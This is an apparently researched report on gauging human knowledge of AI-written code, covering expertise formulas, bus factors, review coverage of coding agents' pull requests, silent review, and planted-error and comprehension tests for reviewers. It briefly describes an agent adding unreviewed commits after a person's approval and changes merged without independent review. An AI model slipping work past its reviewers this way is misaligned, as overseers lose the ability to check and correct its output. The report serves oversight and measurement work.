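If engineers know less about code that AI wrote for them, perhaps they should get less credit for it. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated that correction. They used a newer formula, the degree of expertise or DOE, because it counts the lines a developer added and so allows for subtracting some of them:

DOE = 5.28223 + 0.23173 ln(1 + Adds) + 0.36151 FA − 0.28761 ln(Size) − 0.19421 ln(1 + NumDays)

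Adds is the number of lines the developer has added to the file, and FA is again 1 for whoever created it. Size is the file's length in lines, and NumDays is the number of days since the developer last changed it. Unlike the degree of authorship, this score falls as time passes, so it is more accurate for creators who no longer work on the file.

To find out how much code people copy, the researchers searched GitHub for source files that linked to a shared ChatGPT conversation. They compared the code in each conversation with the lines the developer added in the same commit, and counted only exact matches. On average, developers copied 39% of the code in the conversation. Half of them copied 31% or less, and a quarter copied 66% or more.

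They then took 24 well-known projects and assumed that AI had contributed to a random 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of each developer's files. They subtracted 39% of the lines from each of that developer's commits to those files and recalculated the bus factor. It changed in 87 of the 120 results (24 projects in five scenarios), falling in 86, typically by two people, and rising by one person in the other. For Microsoft's code editor VS Code, it fell from 18 to 16 in the 50% scenario. For the web framework Vue, it stayed at 2 in all five scenarios.

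Subtracting lines can only lower a developer's score, so the direction of these changes isn't very informative. The study does show that a small correction to people's scores is enough to change the bus factor. It can't show how much knowledge any of the 24 projects has lost, since nobody measured what their developers know. Cury and Avelino assumed that copying teaches a developer less than writing does. The 39% is also uncertain, because it came mostly from small repositories with a single contributor, and from people careful enough to save a link to their conversation.

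The simulation is also out of date. Someone who pastes from a chatbot chooses each snippet and fits it into their own file, whereas an agent may write the entire file. The simulation spread AI's contribution evenly, but agents tend to take over some modules completely and barely touch others. It also let developers keep the credit for creating files, even when the AI would have created them.

The formula itself would give misleading scores when agents write much of the code. A developer who created a 200-line file, added 150 of its lines and last changed it 30 days ago would score 4.62. Subtracting 39% of her lines lowers the score to 4.50. If an agent wrote 95% of her lines and the analyst subtracted them all, she would still score 3.95, because the logarithm reduces the effect of the subtraction and she still gets credit for creating the file. Three quarters of the original scores in the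 simulation were below 3.4, so a developer who typed fewer than eight lines of the file would rank among the better-informed ones.

### Wheeler's case against the metrics

*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026), an essay by an independent researcher, argues that no correction can work.

Wheeler begins with an idea from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who in 1985 described programming as theory building. A theory, in this sense, is a working understanding of how a program behaves, why it was written that way and how to change it without breaking it. Programmers build this understanding as they write. For example, a line in a billing program might round every refund down to the nearest cent. The line looks the same whether the tax rules require the rounding or it was merely convenient, but whoever wrote it knows which is true, and so knows whether it is safe to change.

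On this account, version history has only ever recorded who wrote the code, not who understood it. The metrics worked because writing and understanding usually went together. For a long time, nobody could write much code without building at least a temporary theory of it. Wheeler admits there were always exceptions, such as people who pasted in snippets they didn't understand or forgot what they had written.

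When an agent writes a module and a person merges it, that person no longer has to understand the code. They may have studied it, skimmed it or not read it, and in all three cases the history contains the same commit under the same name. Wheeler concludes that this invalidates the whole class of metrics, because code ownership, degree of authorship and the bus factor are all based on the assumption that whoever wrote the code understands it. These metrics can still be calculated, but the results describe how authorship is distributed and are no longer evidence of how knowledge is distributed.

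He then considers the natural defence of adjusting the record: subtracting the lines that agents wrote, giving more weight to commits that somebody reviewed thoroughly, and ignoring merges that happened too quickly for anyone to have read the code. He thinks this can't succeed, because no weighting of the authorship record can show who understands the code. An engineer may understand a module deeply from reading it without having made any commits, while someone with dozens of commits in it may not understand a line. An organization would have to measure comprehension directly, for instance by asking engineers to predict what the system will do with an unfamiliar input, or to find where a given change belongs.

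### How far the argument goes

Wheeler presents no new data. He cites other people's results as corroboration and says they don't prove his case. In one of them, a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, experienced developers using early-2025 tools believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. This is a good reason not to rely on engineers' own opinion of how well they know a module. But the trial was about speed, and it doesn't show that people with many commits no longer understand their code better than people with none.

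Wheeler shows that a commit is now compatible with any level of understanding, but it doesn't follow, as Wheeler concludes, that a commit is no longer evidence of understanding. A long queue outside a restaurant is compatible with terrible food, but it's still some evidence of good food. Authorship remains evidence as long as people who authored the code understand it more often than people who didn't, and whether they do has to be measured.

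The one relevant measurement comes from the error-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues. Participants did about 22 percentage points better on programs they had written alone than on programs they had never seen. For programs they had made with a chatbot, the advantage was about 13 points. In that setting, the link between making code and understanding it was thus some 40% weaker. However, the programs were tiny, and the participants had taken part in making them. Someone who merges 2,000 lines from an agent after a glance has done far less, and might be no better at finding errors in them than someone who has never seen the code.

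Wheeler's claim about reweighting is right for authorship data alone, but it is too broad. Records of who reviewed a change, and for how long, add new evidence rather than reweighting commits. Thongtanunam and colleagues found that reviews helped explain which modules had faults. Wheeler himself cites research in which data on how developers interacted with code revealed knowledge that authorship data had missed. Both kinds of record suggest only that someone spent time on the code, not that they understood it. They should improve the estimate but can't make it certain.

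Wheeler expects incidents to go worse in systems that agents largely wrote if the staff do badly on comprehension tests, even when the bus factor is healthy. When something new goes wrong, he predicts, engineers will take longer to fix it, pass it on to others more often and get the first fix wrong more often. He expects the comprehension tests to predict these outcomes and the bus factor not to. Wheeler says his argument fails if the bus factor predicts the outcome of incidents as well on these systems as it did before AI.

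He believes nobody can run this experiment yet, because there is no way to measure comprehension across a whole system and team. But half of the experiment doesn't need such a measure. Many companies already record how long each incident lasts and who resolved it. A company could calculate bus factors for its modules and check whether they predict slow repairs equally well in old human-written modules and in new agent-written ones. Comparing the results with the past is harder, because the older studies linked ownership to faults and the bus factor to abandonment, so it's unclear how well either ever predicted how incidents were handled.

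Agents also make repair times harder to interpret. Some developers told Lyu and colleagues that when code they don't understand breaks, they give the bug to an agent and rerun the tests. If this works, a module that nobody understands may still be repaired quickly. A fair test would have to separate the incidents that people solved from those that agents solved, or look at incidents in which the agent's first fix failed.

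### Choosing which units to test

Even if Wheeler is largely right, an organization can't test everyone on everything, so it needs a starting point. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* treats the distribution of ownership as one piece of evidence, alongside review coverage and whether several people can explain a component. The authorship metrics take almost no effort to run, and the consequences of their errors depend on whether they overstate or understate what people know.

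If the history correctly separates agents from people, the typical mistake is a false alarm. A file may be scored as an orphan even though Ana has read all the agent's changes and understands it. A short test would show this. If the history records the agent's work under Ana's name, the score will typically credit her with knowledge she may lack, and nobody will check until something breaks. Correct attribution therefore matters more than the choice of formula, and a unit whose attribution is unknown should go on the list for testing whatever its score.

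For each unit, it makes sense to record which human authors still work at the organization, when each last changed the unit, who else has reviewed it, and what share of it agents wrote. Among units where an error would be serious, those with no remaining human author come first, followed by those with only one. A unit whose only authors are on long leave or have moved to other teams counts as having none, because those authors can't be called on to find an error.

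The list should also include some randomly picked units that look well covered. Suppose a company tests its staff on 15 modules that have a human author and 15 that don't. If someone can explain the code in 12 of the modules with a human author and only 5 of those without, authorship is still a useful guide at that company, which can keep using it to decide where to test next. If the results are 8 and 7, Wheeler's criticism probably applies there, and the company should choose modules by how much damage an error would do. With so few modules, only a large difference means much, so the company should add to both groups as it tests more of its code.

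## Measuring which AI changes a person reviewed

Review records help show who knows a piece of code, and they are the main routine evidence that a person looked at an agent's work before the organization accepted it. Most companies that use pull requests already have these records, but they are easy to misread because a recorded "review" can be anything from an hour's careful reading to a bot's comment.

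### Coverage, participation and expertise

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh and colleagues, 2014) uses two measures. Review coverage is the proportion of changes that somebody reviewed, and review participation is how involved the reviewers were. A later version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), adds reviewer expertise, which is how well the reviewers know the area being changed.

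Suppose an agent makes five changes to a payment module and a person approves every one, so coverage is 100%. Participation is still close to zero if each approval came within a minute and without a comment. Expertise is also low if the approver normally designs web pages.

The researchers examined three open-source systems: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process scientific and medical images. They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. In the later version, they also found a significant link between expertise and defects. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, report that the research they surveyed also found fewer defects after release where more people took part in reviews, and where the reviewers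 had more experience and knew the project better.

These are correlations, and people rather than AI agents wrote the code. A team in a hurry may skimp on both reviews and tests, so the missing tests could account for some of the defects. The size of the link can also depend on which other features of a component the statistical model includes. So the figure of two defects doesn't predict how many defects will result if an agent's change goes unreviewed.

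Coverage is the easiest of the three to count, but high coverage is weak evidence that anyone could have found an error. Low coverage is more informative. If nobody reviewed 40 changes to the refund code, the organization accepted them on trust, no matter how good its engineers are.

### Calculating coverage for AI changes

For AI-written work, coverage is a simple fraction:

c = accepted AI changes that an independent person reviewed ÷ all accepted AI changes

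The denominator should include only changes that the organization accepted, since rejected pull requests never reach users. It should include commits made directly to the main branch without a pull request. These are the changes least likely to have had a reviewer, and they are easy to forget because review tools don't list them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counts a merged pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. Pull requests that authors merged themselves stay in the denominator of the review rate. The time limit makes recent months comparable with older ones and excludes little activity, because more than 97% of the reviews, comments and merges in the periods checked came within eight weeks.

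They also remove reviews by bots. Some bots use ordinary user accounts, which they recognize by names ending in, for example, "-bot" or "-ci". The pattern is strict enough that a person called "talbot" still counts as human.

The phrase "other than its author" is ambiguous when an agent writes the change. If Ana asks an agent for a change and the agent opens the pull request from its own account, her approval counts as a review by another person. If the agent runs on Ana's computer and submits under her name, she is the author and the same approval doesn't count. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of public projects, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work got more independent review than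 human work if the developer who invoked the agent counted as a reviewer, and less if that developer counted as the author.

A company can avoid the problem by recording who asked for each change and giving that person's review a category of its own. Suppose it accepted 200 AI-written changes last quarter, and each one goes into the lowest row of this table that fits it:

| What the record shows | Changes |
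|---|---|
| Direct commit, no pull request | 20 |
| Pull request with no recorded review | 27 |
| Review by AI only | 45 |
| A person gave the agent instructions | 18 |
| The person who asked for the change reviewed it | 36 |
| Another person reviewed it | 54 |

Coverage is 54 out of 200, or 27%. For the same quarter, a dashboard that counted every pull request with some recorded review activity would show 153 out of 180, or 85%, and one that counted any human activity would show 108 out of 180, or 60%.

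Ana's review of the 36 changes in the fifth row has some value because she knows what she wanted, which a colleague may have to guess. But if her request was ambiguous, she will tend to read the result with her own meaning in mind and may miss what the agent misunderstood.

Instructions are harder to classify. A comment that tells the agent to fix a failing test shows that somebody saw the test fail, which they could do without opening the code. But if a comment tells the agent to round refunds down instead of up, somebody read the code and found an error, so the comment counts as a review even though it is phrased as an instruction. The row has only 18 changes, so a person can read the comments and move some of the changes down the table.

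AI reviews belong in their own row because the company has to test separately how many errors they catch. The row should also name the product that did the review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) distinguishes reviews by the same product that wrote the code from reviews by a different one, and a company can't make that comparison later if it doesn't log the product.

Counting changes can also overstate how much a team reviews if it reviews the small changes and accepts the large ones without review. If the 54 reviewed changes averaged 40 lines and the other 146 averaged 300, colleagues reviewed 27% of the changes but under 5% of the changed lines. It's worth calculating both percentages for each unit, because the company's average can be respectable even if nobody reviewed any changes to the payment module.

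### How people respond to agents' pull requests

The largest published counts come from the AIDev dataset of public pull requests. Duma and colleagues looked for any sign of review in its curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. They found no recorded review on 61.4% and reviews by AI alone on another 22.7%. People took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

The difference disappeared when agents and people were compared within the same repositories, which suggests that reviewers weren't neglecting agents' work in particular. People took part in the review of 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to have some recorded review, at 71.1% against 65.5%.

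Subtracting the pull requests in these shared repositories from the total leaves about 24,000 from agents, in repositories with no human pull requests in the sample. People took part in only about 10% of those. So the project a change went to made far more difference than whether an agent wrote it. A company might well find the same among its teams, and would then do better to look at particular teams' habits than to write a general rule about AI.

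But people reviewed agents' work quite differently from human work. In the shared repositories, 25.2% of the reviewed pull requests written by humans had only human reviewers, compared with 8.1% of those written by agents. Of the comments people left on agents' work, 25.9% were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human work.

Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with text rules. A comment that combined an agent's name with a command such as "fix" or "rebase" counted as an instruction. The rules correctly classified 96.5% of the 800 comments that the researchers checked by hand. But every comment that matched no rule counted as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The researchers had tried to separate such remarks from substantive criticism but gave up because the boundary was too unstable. The 15.9% therefore includes pull requests on which a person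 only said thank you.

The researchers may also have made the opposite error of undercounting reviews, because they treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though somebody could have read and approved it without writing anything. They also included pull requests that nobody merged, so their percentages don't measure coverage as the formula above defines it.

### Work submitted under a developer's own name

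Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, started from the same dataset and found a large gap between AI and human work. They classified the agents' pull requests from bot accounts as AI-only and those from ordinary accounts as joint work by a person and an AI. For comparison, they collected 174,567 human pull requests from the same repositories and months.

They then counted the pull requests that had no comment or review from any person other than the one who opened them. Their counts for merged pull requests give these shares:

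| Who made the change | Merged | No response from another person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, under a bot account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| Person with AI | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| Person with AI, no prior ownership of the project's code | 13,618 | 87% |
| Person alone | 140,042 | 19.8% |

The third row is a subset of the second. Its result is surprising because newcomers usually get more scrutiny than regular contributors. People without prior ownership who worked without AI got slightly more comments and reviews than established contributors. But when people without prior ownership worked with AI, projects merged their changes in about four hours on average, compared with more than three and a half days for those who worked without it.

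Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI for the easy jobs, which need little discussion. Some of the apparent newcomers may also have been regulars, because the researchers measured ownership with git blame at the commit just before each project's first pull request made with AI, and didn't merge the different usernames of one person. A developer who founded a project and used an agent from the first day would have been recorded as owning nothing.

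Genuine outsiders usually can't merge their own changes, because a project gives that permission only to people it trusts. If their work was merged, someone inside the project must have accepted it, but the record doesn't show whether that person read it first.

### Why the two studies disagree

Duma and colleagues found that people respond to agents' work and human work at the same rate, but Gao and colleagues found that people respond to human work about four times as often as to work that people made with AI. The two teams used much of the same data, and their results differ mostly because they counted different things.

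Unlike Gao and colleagues, Duma and colleagues grouped all agents' pull requests together, whichever account opened them. Combining the two kinds of account in Gao and colleagues' data gives a response rate of about 36% for merged pull requests, even though the rate is 98% for one kind and 21% for the other.

That contrast is partly an artefact of the rule about authors. A single comment from the developer who set the AI to work counts as a human response if a bot account opened the pull request, but nothing they write counts if the pull request is in their own name. Developers may have read the code equally carefully in both cases, so the 1.7% doesn't show that pull requests from bot accounts get independent scrutiny.

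The teams also counted different responses. Gao and colleagues accepted any comment or review by another person. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had approved it. This probably explains much of the difference in the human figures, where about 80% of merged pull requests had a response in one study and 31% of all pull requests had human participation in the other. Experienced colleagues often approve each other's work without commenting, and only Gao and colleagues' method counts those approvals.

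Gao and colleagues' method is closer to what a company needs if it wants to know whether an independent person reviewed a change, provided that whoever requested the change counts as an author. The company would then find developers who submit agents' work under their own names and merge it without anyone else's review, whom a count of bot accounts misses.

### Coverage in 2026

The AIDev pull requests date from 2025 and earlier, when coding agents were new. Since then, projects seem to have become less willing to accept agents' work without reviewing it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026.

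The most recent large count is by Bodkin and colleagues, who followed 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI, up to June 2026. In that month, people other than the author had reviewed 71.2% of the merged pull requests with traces of AI and 78.8% of those without. Many of those without traces presumably also contain AI-written code, since the traces are easy to lose.

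That gap of nearly eight points depends on how the rates are averaged. Those figures count every pull request equally, so a few busy repositories can dominate. When the researchers averaged over repositories instead, weighting each by its number of regular contributors, the rates were 78.1% and 78.2%. Most contributors work on repositories that review AI changes as often as other changes, and a few busy repositories with lighter review pull the overall rate down.

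People were less likely to review changes from the accounts that submitted the most. Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and people reviewed only 19.8% of those accounts' merged pull requests in June. These accounts made about 15% of that month's merged changes but nearly 39% of the unreviewed ones. The researchers classified them by volume alone and didn't check how much AI they used. An easy first step for a company might be to sort last quarter's merged changes by account and look at the accounts with the most.

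Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) is less reassuring, though its sample is much smaller. It covers 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 55.7% of them. The rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, but the sample is too small to rank the six agents, and even the overall figure could be off by six or seven percentage points.

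All of these projects work in public, but companies rarely publish their own coverage. Bodkin and colleagues found that none of the leading AI developers had released figures on how well people understand what agents produce. Those companies do report how often staff intervene in an agent's work, but an intervention could mean that somebody read the code or only that the program crashed. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages in which companies adopt AI and placed Anthropic at the third. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the safeguards at that stage include automatic reviews, and people step in only in exceptional cases. A company that works this way will have low coverage by design.

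Most respondents to the LeadDev survey said that developers review most or all AI-generated code by hand. Any of their employers could check this in an afternoon by running the calculation above on its own repositories, though the result would show little about how thorough the reviews were. Even outside the high-volume accounts, only 20% to 26% of the merged pull requests that Bodkin and colleagues studied had a human comment on a specific line, and comments have become rarer relative to the amount of code.

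### Silent review

A merge with no comments doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the change. An engineer may read an agent's change for half an hour, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. This silent review leaves the same record as merging the change without opening it.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how often the reasoning behind a decision is lost. The researchers inspected 717 closed pull requests by agents by hand, all from repositories with at least 500 stars, and excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed.

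Of the 353 rejected changes, 35.7% had visibly failed, for instance because the tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for housekeeping reasons, such as being duplicated or abandoned. The researchers could find no reason for the remaining 33.1%. Because nearly two thirds of these rejections had no recorded connection with an error, a company can't use its rejection rate to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

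Of the 364 merged AI changes, 79.1% had no revisions in response to feedback and no commits by a reviewer. Reviewers visibly shaped 15.4%, half through comments that the agent acted on and half by changing the code themselves. These interventions mostly concerned missing tests, configuration and the project's conventions, and less often the code's purpose. The other 5.5% had too little recorded to classify.

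Reviewers' own commits are worth counting when the company looks for people who know a unit. A person has to understand at least the part of an agent's code they change to avoid breaking it, so a reviewer's changes are better evidence of understanding than an approval. A reviewer who merges code without revisions may still have checked it carefully, since good code needs none.

A company can estimate how much silent review it has by asking. In the example with 200 changes, 47 had no recorded review of any kind. Suppose that for 12 of these, a colleague who hadn't asked for the change can describe what they checked before it went in. The records of the 54 reviewed changes need the same treatment, because an approval can be as empty as a silent merge. Suppose that 9 of them were several hundred lines long and somebody approved them within a minute. The corrected coverage is

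(54 + 12 − 9) ÷ 200 = 28.5%

The total is still close to 27%, but 21 changes have switched between reviewed and unreviewed. Those switches matter more than the total for a map of individual units, because the 9 hasty approvals might all be in one module.

Asking works only while people remember, so it's better to log reviews as they happen. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review about what makes an AI-written pull request worth their time. The respondents wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence beyond the automatic tests, a person who answers questions, and a named owner after the merge. Much of this is also what an organization would want to know a year later. A useful log entry could hold:

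- who asked for the change, and which agent wrote it;
- who reviewed it, and which version they saw;
- which parts they read;
- what they judged it against, such as a written specification, a case with a known answer or their own knowledge of the system;
- which parts they could not judge;
- who is responsible for the code from now on.

The version matters because an agent can add commits after an approval. If a reviewer approves 50 lines on Monday and the agent adds 200 on Tuesday, nobody has reviewed most of the merged code. Teams can set GitHub to cancel an approval when new commits arrive, and should probably do so wherever an agent can keep working on an open pull request.

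The entry about parts the reviewer could not judge is the most valuable for finding blind spots, but ordinary review tools lack one and only let reviewers approve, comment or ask for changes. An engineer who understands the code but not the tax rule behind it will usually approve, and the record will show the change as reviewed. If the form lets reviewers write "didn't check the tax rule", and nobody holds it against them, the company gets a list of possible blind spots from the people best placed to notice them.

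Logging takes up reviewers' already limited time, and people under pressure will paste in the same sentence every time or have an AI write the entry. A company can reduce these problems by asking for only a line or two, and only in units where an error would be serious. Some tools could record which files a reviewer opened and for how long, without any typing. That would expose approvals of code that nobody opened, but staff may resent the monitoring, and the record wouldn't distinguish studying a file from leaving it open.

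## Testing whether reviewers can find the errors

A review log may show that Ana approved 92 of the 100 AI-written changes she reviewed last quarter, but not whether she would have noticed a serious error. Suppose ten of the 100 changes contained one. The log would look the same whether she found eight of the errors and rejected those changes, or missed all ten and rejected eight good changes because she disliked their style. Her detection rate (the share of serious errors she finds) would be 80% in the first case and 0% in the second.

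Nobody can calculate a detection rate from ordinary records, because those records leave out the errors that everyone missed. Bug reports from users reveal some of those errors, but often months later. To measure detection, an organization has to give reviewers work whose errors it already knows.

### Approval rates over time

A change in how often people approve is just as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews written over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people in the AIDev dataset, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The researchers sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into deciles. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the earliest decile to 42.4% in the latest, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews were comments without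 a verdict. Comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

These people may have stopped reading closely after approving many harmless changes. Or their trust may have been justified, because the agents were making fewer mistakes.

Yu and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. In January 2025, people approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones from the same repositories. By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1%, and by July approval of agents' work had risen to 41.7%. The human group is the same 6,618 pull requests, which include some unlabelled AI work. Agents' changes didn't get smaller either. Approval rose with the number of agents' changes a person had reviewed, rather than with the date. A general improvement in agents should have raised approval among new and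 experienced reviewers alike.

Yu and colleagues consider the drop in comments the best evidence of habituation, since a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent could still inspect its work as closely as before. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But comments record a reviewer's objections rather than their attention. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, a careful reviewer will approve more of its work and comment less. Experience could also improve the code, because the reviewer is often the person who set the task, and someone who has used an agent for months learns which tasks suit it and how to describe them.

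The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if agents had improved. Agarwal and colleagues also note that studies using AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on the agents, repositories and thresholds they chose. Habituation and better code probably both raised approval. Testing the same reviewers at intervals could separate the two effects, because habituated reviewers will find fewer known errors over time, while reviewers whose trust is justified will keep finding as many as they did at the start.

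### Planted-error tests

In a planted-error test, someone puts known faults into changes and counts how many the reviewers find. A simple version has five steps:

1. Copy some real AI-written changes to the unit.
2. Put one serious fault into each of most copies, and leave the others unaltered as controls.
3. Give the copies to reviewers as pull requests, in a duplicate of the repository that can't release anything to users.
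4. Count a fault as found only if the reviewer points it out, not if they reject the change for some other reason.
5. Divide the number of faults found by the number planted, and calculate separately what share of the controls the reviewers rejected.

Putting the changes in the normal review queue is more realistic, but then the company needs to block them from merging automatically and keep a list of every planted fault, so that none reaches users. In both versions, staff should know that such tests take place, though not necessarily when.

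The controls are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every error without telling good work from bad. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) illustrates the problem, although its reviewers were AI models rather than people. The researchers planted 65 faults in their software and added 69 clean changes. The models they tried as reviewers found between 31 and 46 of the 47 faults that reached review, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. The models that found the most faults also rejected the most clean work. The main reviewer rejected 46 faulty changes, but 2 of them for the wrong reason, so counting rejections alone would also have slightly overstated detection.

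Reviewers should take the test with their usual tools, since tools affect the result. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists earlier code review experiments, several of which counted the bugs people found. In one, 11 practitioners and students found more bugs in less time with a tool that traces what a change affects.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose a company's reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors. Their estimated detection rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%, but another 20 errors might have given a different result. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, reviewers would find 12 or more of 20 errors only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 81%, they would find 12 or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

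Finding none of ten errors seems conclusive but leaves a lot of room. If a reviewer's true detection rate is d, the chance of missing ten errors in a row is (1 − d)^10. For a rate of 26%, that is

(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

A reviewer who normally finds about a quarter of errors will miss all ten about one time in 20. Finding none of the ten therefore rules out detection rates above roughly 26%, with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 20%. The standard-error formula that worked for the inventory fails here because it gives a standard error of zero whenever the result is 0% or 100%.

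| Errors found | Estimated rate | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | up to 26% (one-sided) |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | at least 55% (one-sided) |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

Few companies will plant 100 errors in one module, so most can't expect a precise detection rate for each module. Ten errors are too few to rank two competent reviewers, but they are enough to distinguish a module where reviewers find eight from one where they find none, which is the distinction that matters most in a search for blind spots.

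All of these ranges assume that each planted error is an independent trial. If four reviewers get five errors each, the results for one person will tend to resemble each other, because a strong reviewer finds most of their five and a weak one finds few. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of errors per reviewer and r, which usually lies between 0 and 1, measures how alike one reviewer's results are. If r is 0.3, the 20 errors are worth only about nine independent ones:

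20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 9

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested AI reviewers on only eight cases. One set-up made no errors in 178 claims, which under the usual formula puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 2.1%. Kwon declined to present that as a limit on the true error rate because the claims weren't independent. Eight cases are also too few for most comparisons between methods. If one method wins on five cases and ties on the rest, the chance of a result that lopsided between equally good methods is 6.25%, so the result doesn't meet the customary 5% threshold, which would take six wins and no losses.

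### How the scores can mislead

A company can get almost any detection rate by choosing which faults to plant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, although reaching either limit should have been enough. Across these programs, the share of reviews that caught the error ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge was needed to spot it. For a program that estimated interest rates by the wrong method, all five reviews raised an unrelated point and declared the code correct. A person who didn't know the convention would probably do no better.

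Researchers often plant much simpler faults. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a study with 917 students and 2,636 sessions, in which Oertel and colleagues put bugs into AI-generated code that the students were using. Most of the bugs were small slips in one place, such as a reversed condition, a swapped plus or minus sign, or a number that was too high or too low by one. A reviewer can spot some of these without knowing what the program is for. Agents' most dangerous errors are likely to be misunderstandings of the task, so a company should plant some of those as well. Its incident records are a good source, since they contain errors that its own reviewers missed.

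If nobody on the staff understands a unit, nobody there knows enough to invent a subtle fault for it. The staff can instead undo an old bug fix, which brings back a real error, or alter the code mechanically and keep only the changes that affect what the program does. If the unit is important enough, an outside expert can design the faults.

People also look harder when they know they are taking a test, so the score from an announced test is best treated as an upper limit on what the same people would catch in their ordinary work. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues knew they were taking a test. The researchers planted four errors in some programs and five in others so that nobody could stop at an expected total.

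People who review code they wrote have an advantage that may not last. Participants said they recognized 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in code they made with a chatbot. They took the test in the same session, while their memory was fresh. An engineer who does well on code from last week might do much worse on it next year, so the result should be recorded with the date of the test.

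Reviewers can game the test by comparing the altered change with the original, warning their colleagues or handing the whole review to an AI. Tying pay to the score would encourage this. If reviewers normally use AI to review, the company should test them both with and without it, because only the score without it shows what the person can detect.

### Comprehension tests

A comprehension test takes less preparation, because nobody has to build faulty changes. An examiner could ask an engineer three kinds of question about a refund module:

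- **Predict what it does.** A customer buys four $20 items with a $20 voucher and returns one of them. How much does the program refund?
- **Find where a change belongs.** Which files would need to change to extend the refund period from 30 days to 45?
- **Explain a design choice.** Why does the program round refunds down to the nearest cent?

Wheeler proposed prediction and location questions like these. Predictions are the easiest to mark, since the examiner can run the program. For location questions, the examiner can choose a past change and check which files it affected. Explanations are much harder to mark, because someone has to know the real reason. If an agent chose the rounding rule and nobody recorded why, an engineer may give a convincing explanation that is wrong.

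Some questions are so easy that people can answer them without having seen the code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *(Im)Paired Programming* by giving 12 of their questions to two students who had never seen it. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. A company can give its test to an engineer from another team, and should rewrite the test if that engineer passes.

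Engineers can prepare for the test by having an AI summarize the module. If they learn how the module works, the test has done some good, but they may only have memorized the summary. Unfamiliar inputs and in-person follow-up questions make it harder to rely on memorization.

Someone can pass a comprehension test honestly and still miss errors. An engineer who understands the refund module perfectly may miss a wrong condition on line 1,400 of a large change, while someone who can't recall how the module works may find it given an hour with the code. It therefore makes sense to use comprehension tests to identify who might be able to check a unit, and to test reviewers with planted errors only in the units where a miss would be most serious.

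### Experiments on people who code with AI

Balepur and colleagues used their questions to test how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They asked 54 computer science students, who did not know that questions would follow, to build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited the files directly. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

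The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, conventionally a large difference, when asked to recognize parts of their own code or say what a part was for. The experiment found no such clear gap on questions about how the game would behave if the code changed. It is therefore better evidence that students didn't remember their code or know its purpose than that they couldn't predict its behaviour.

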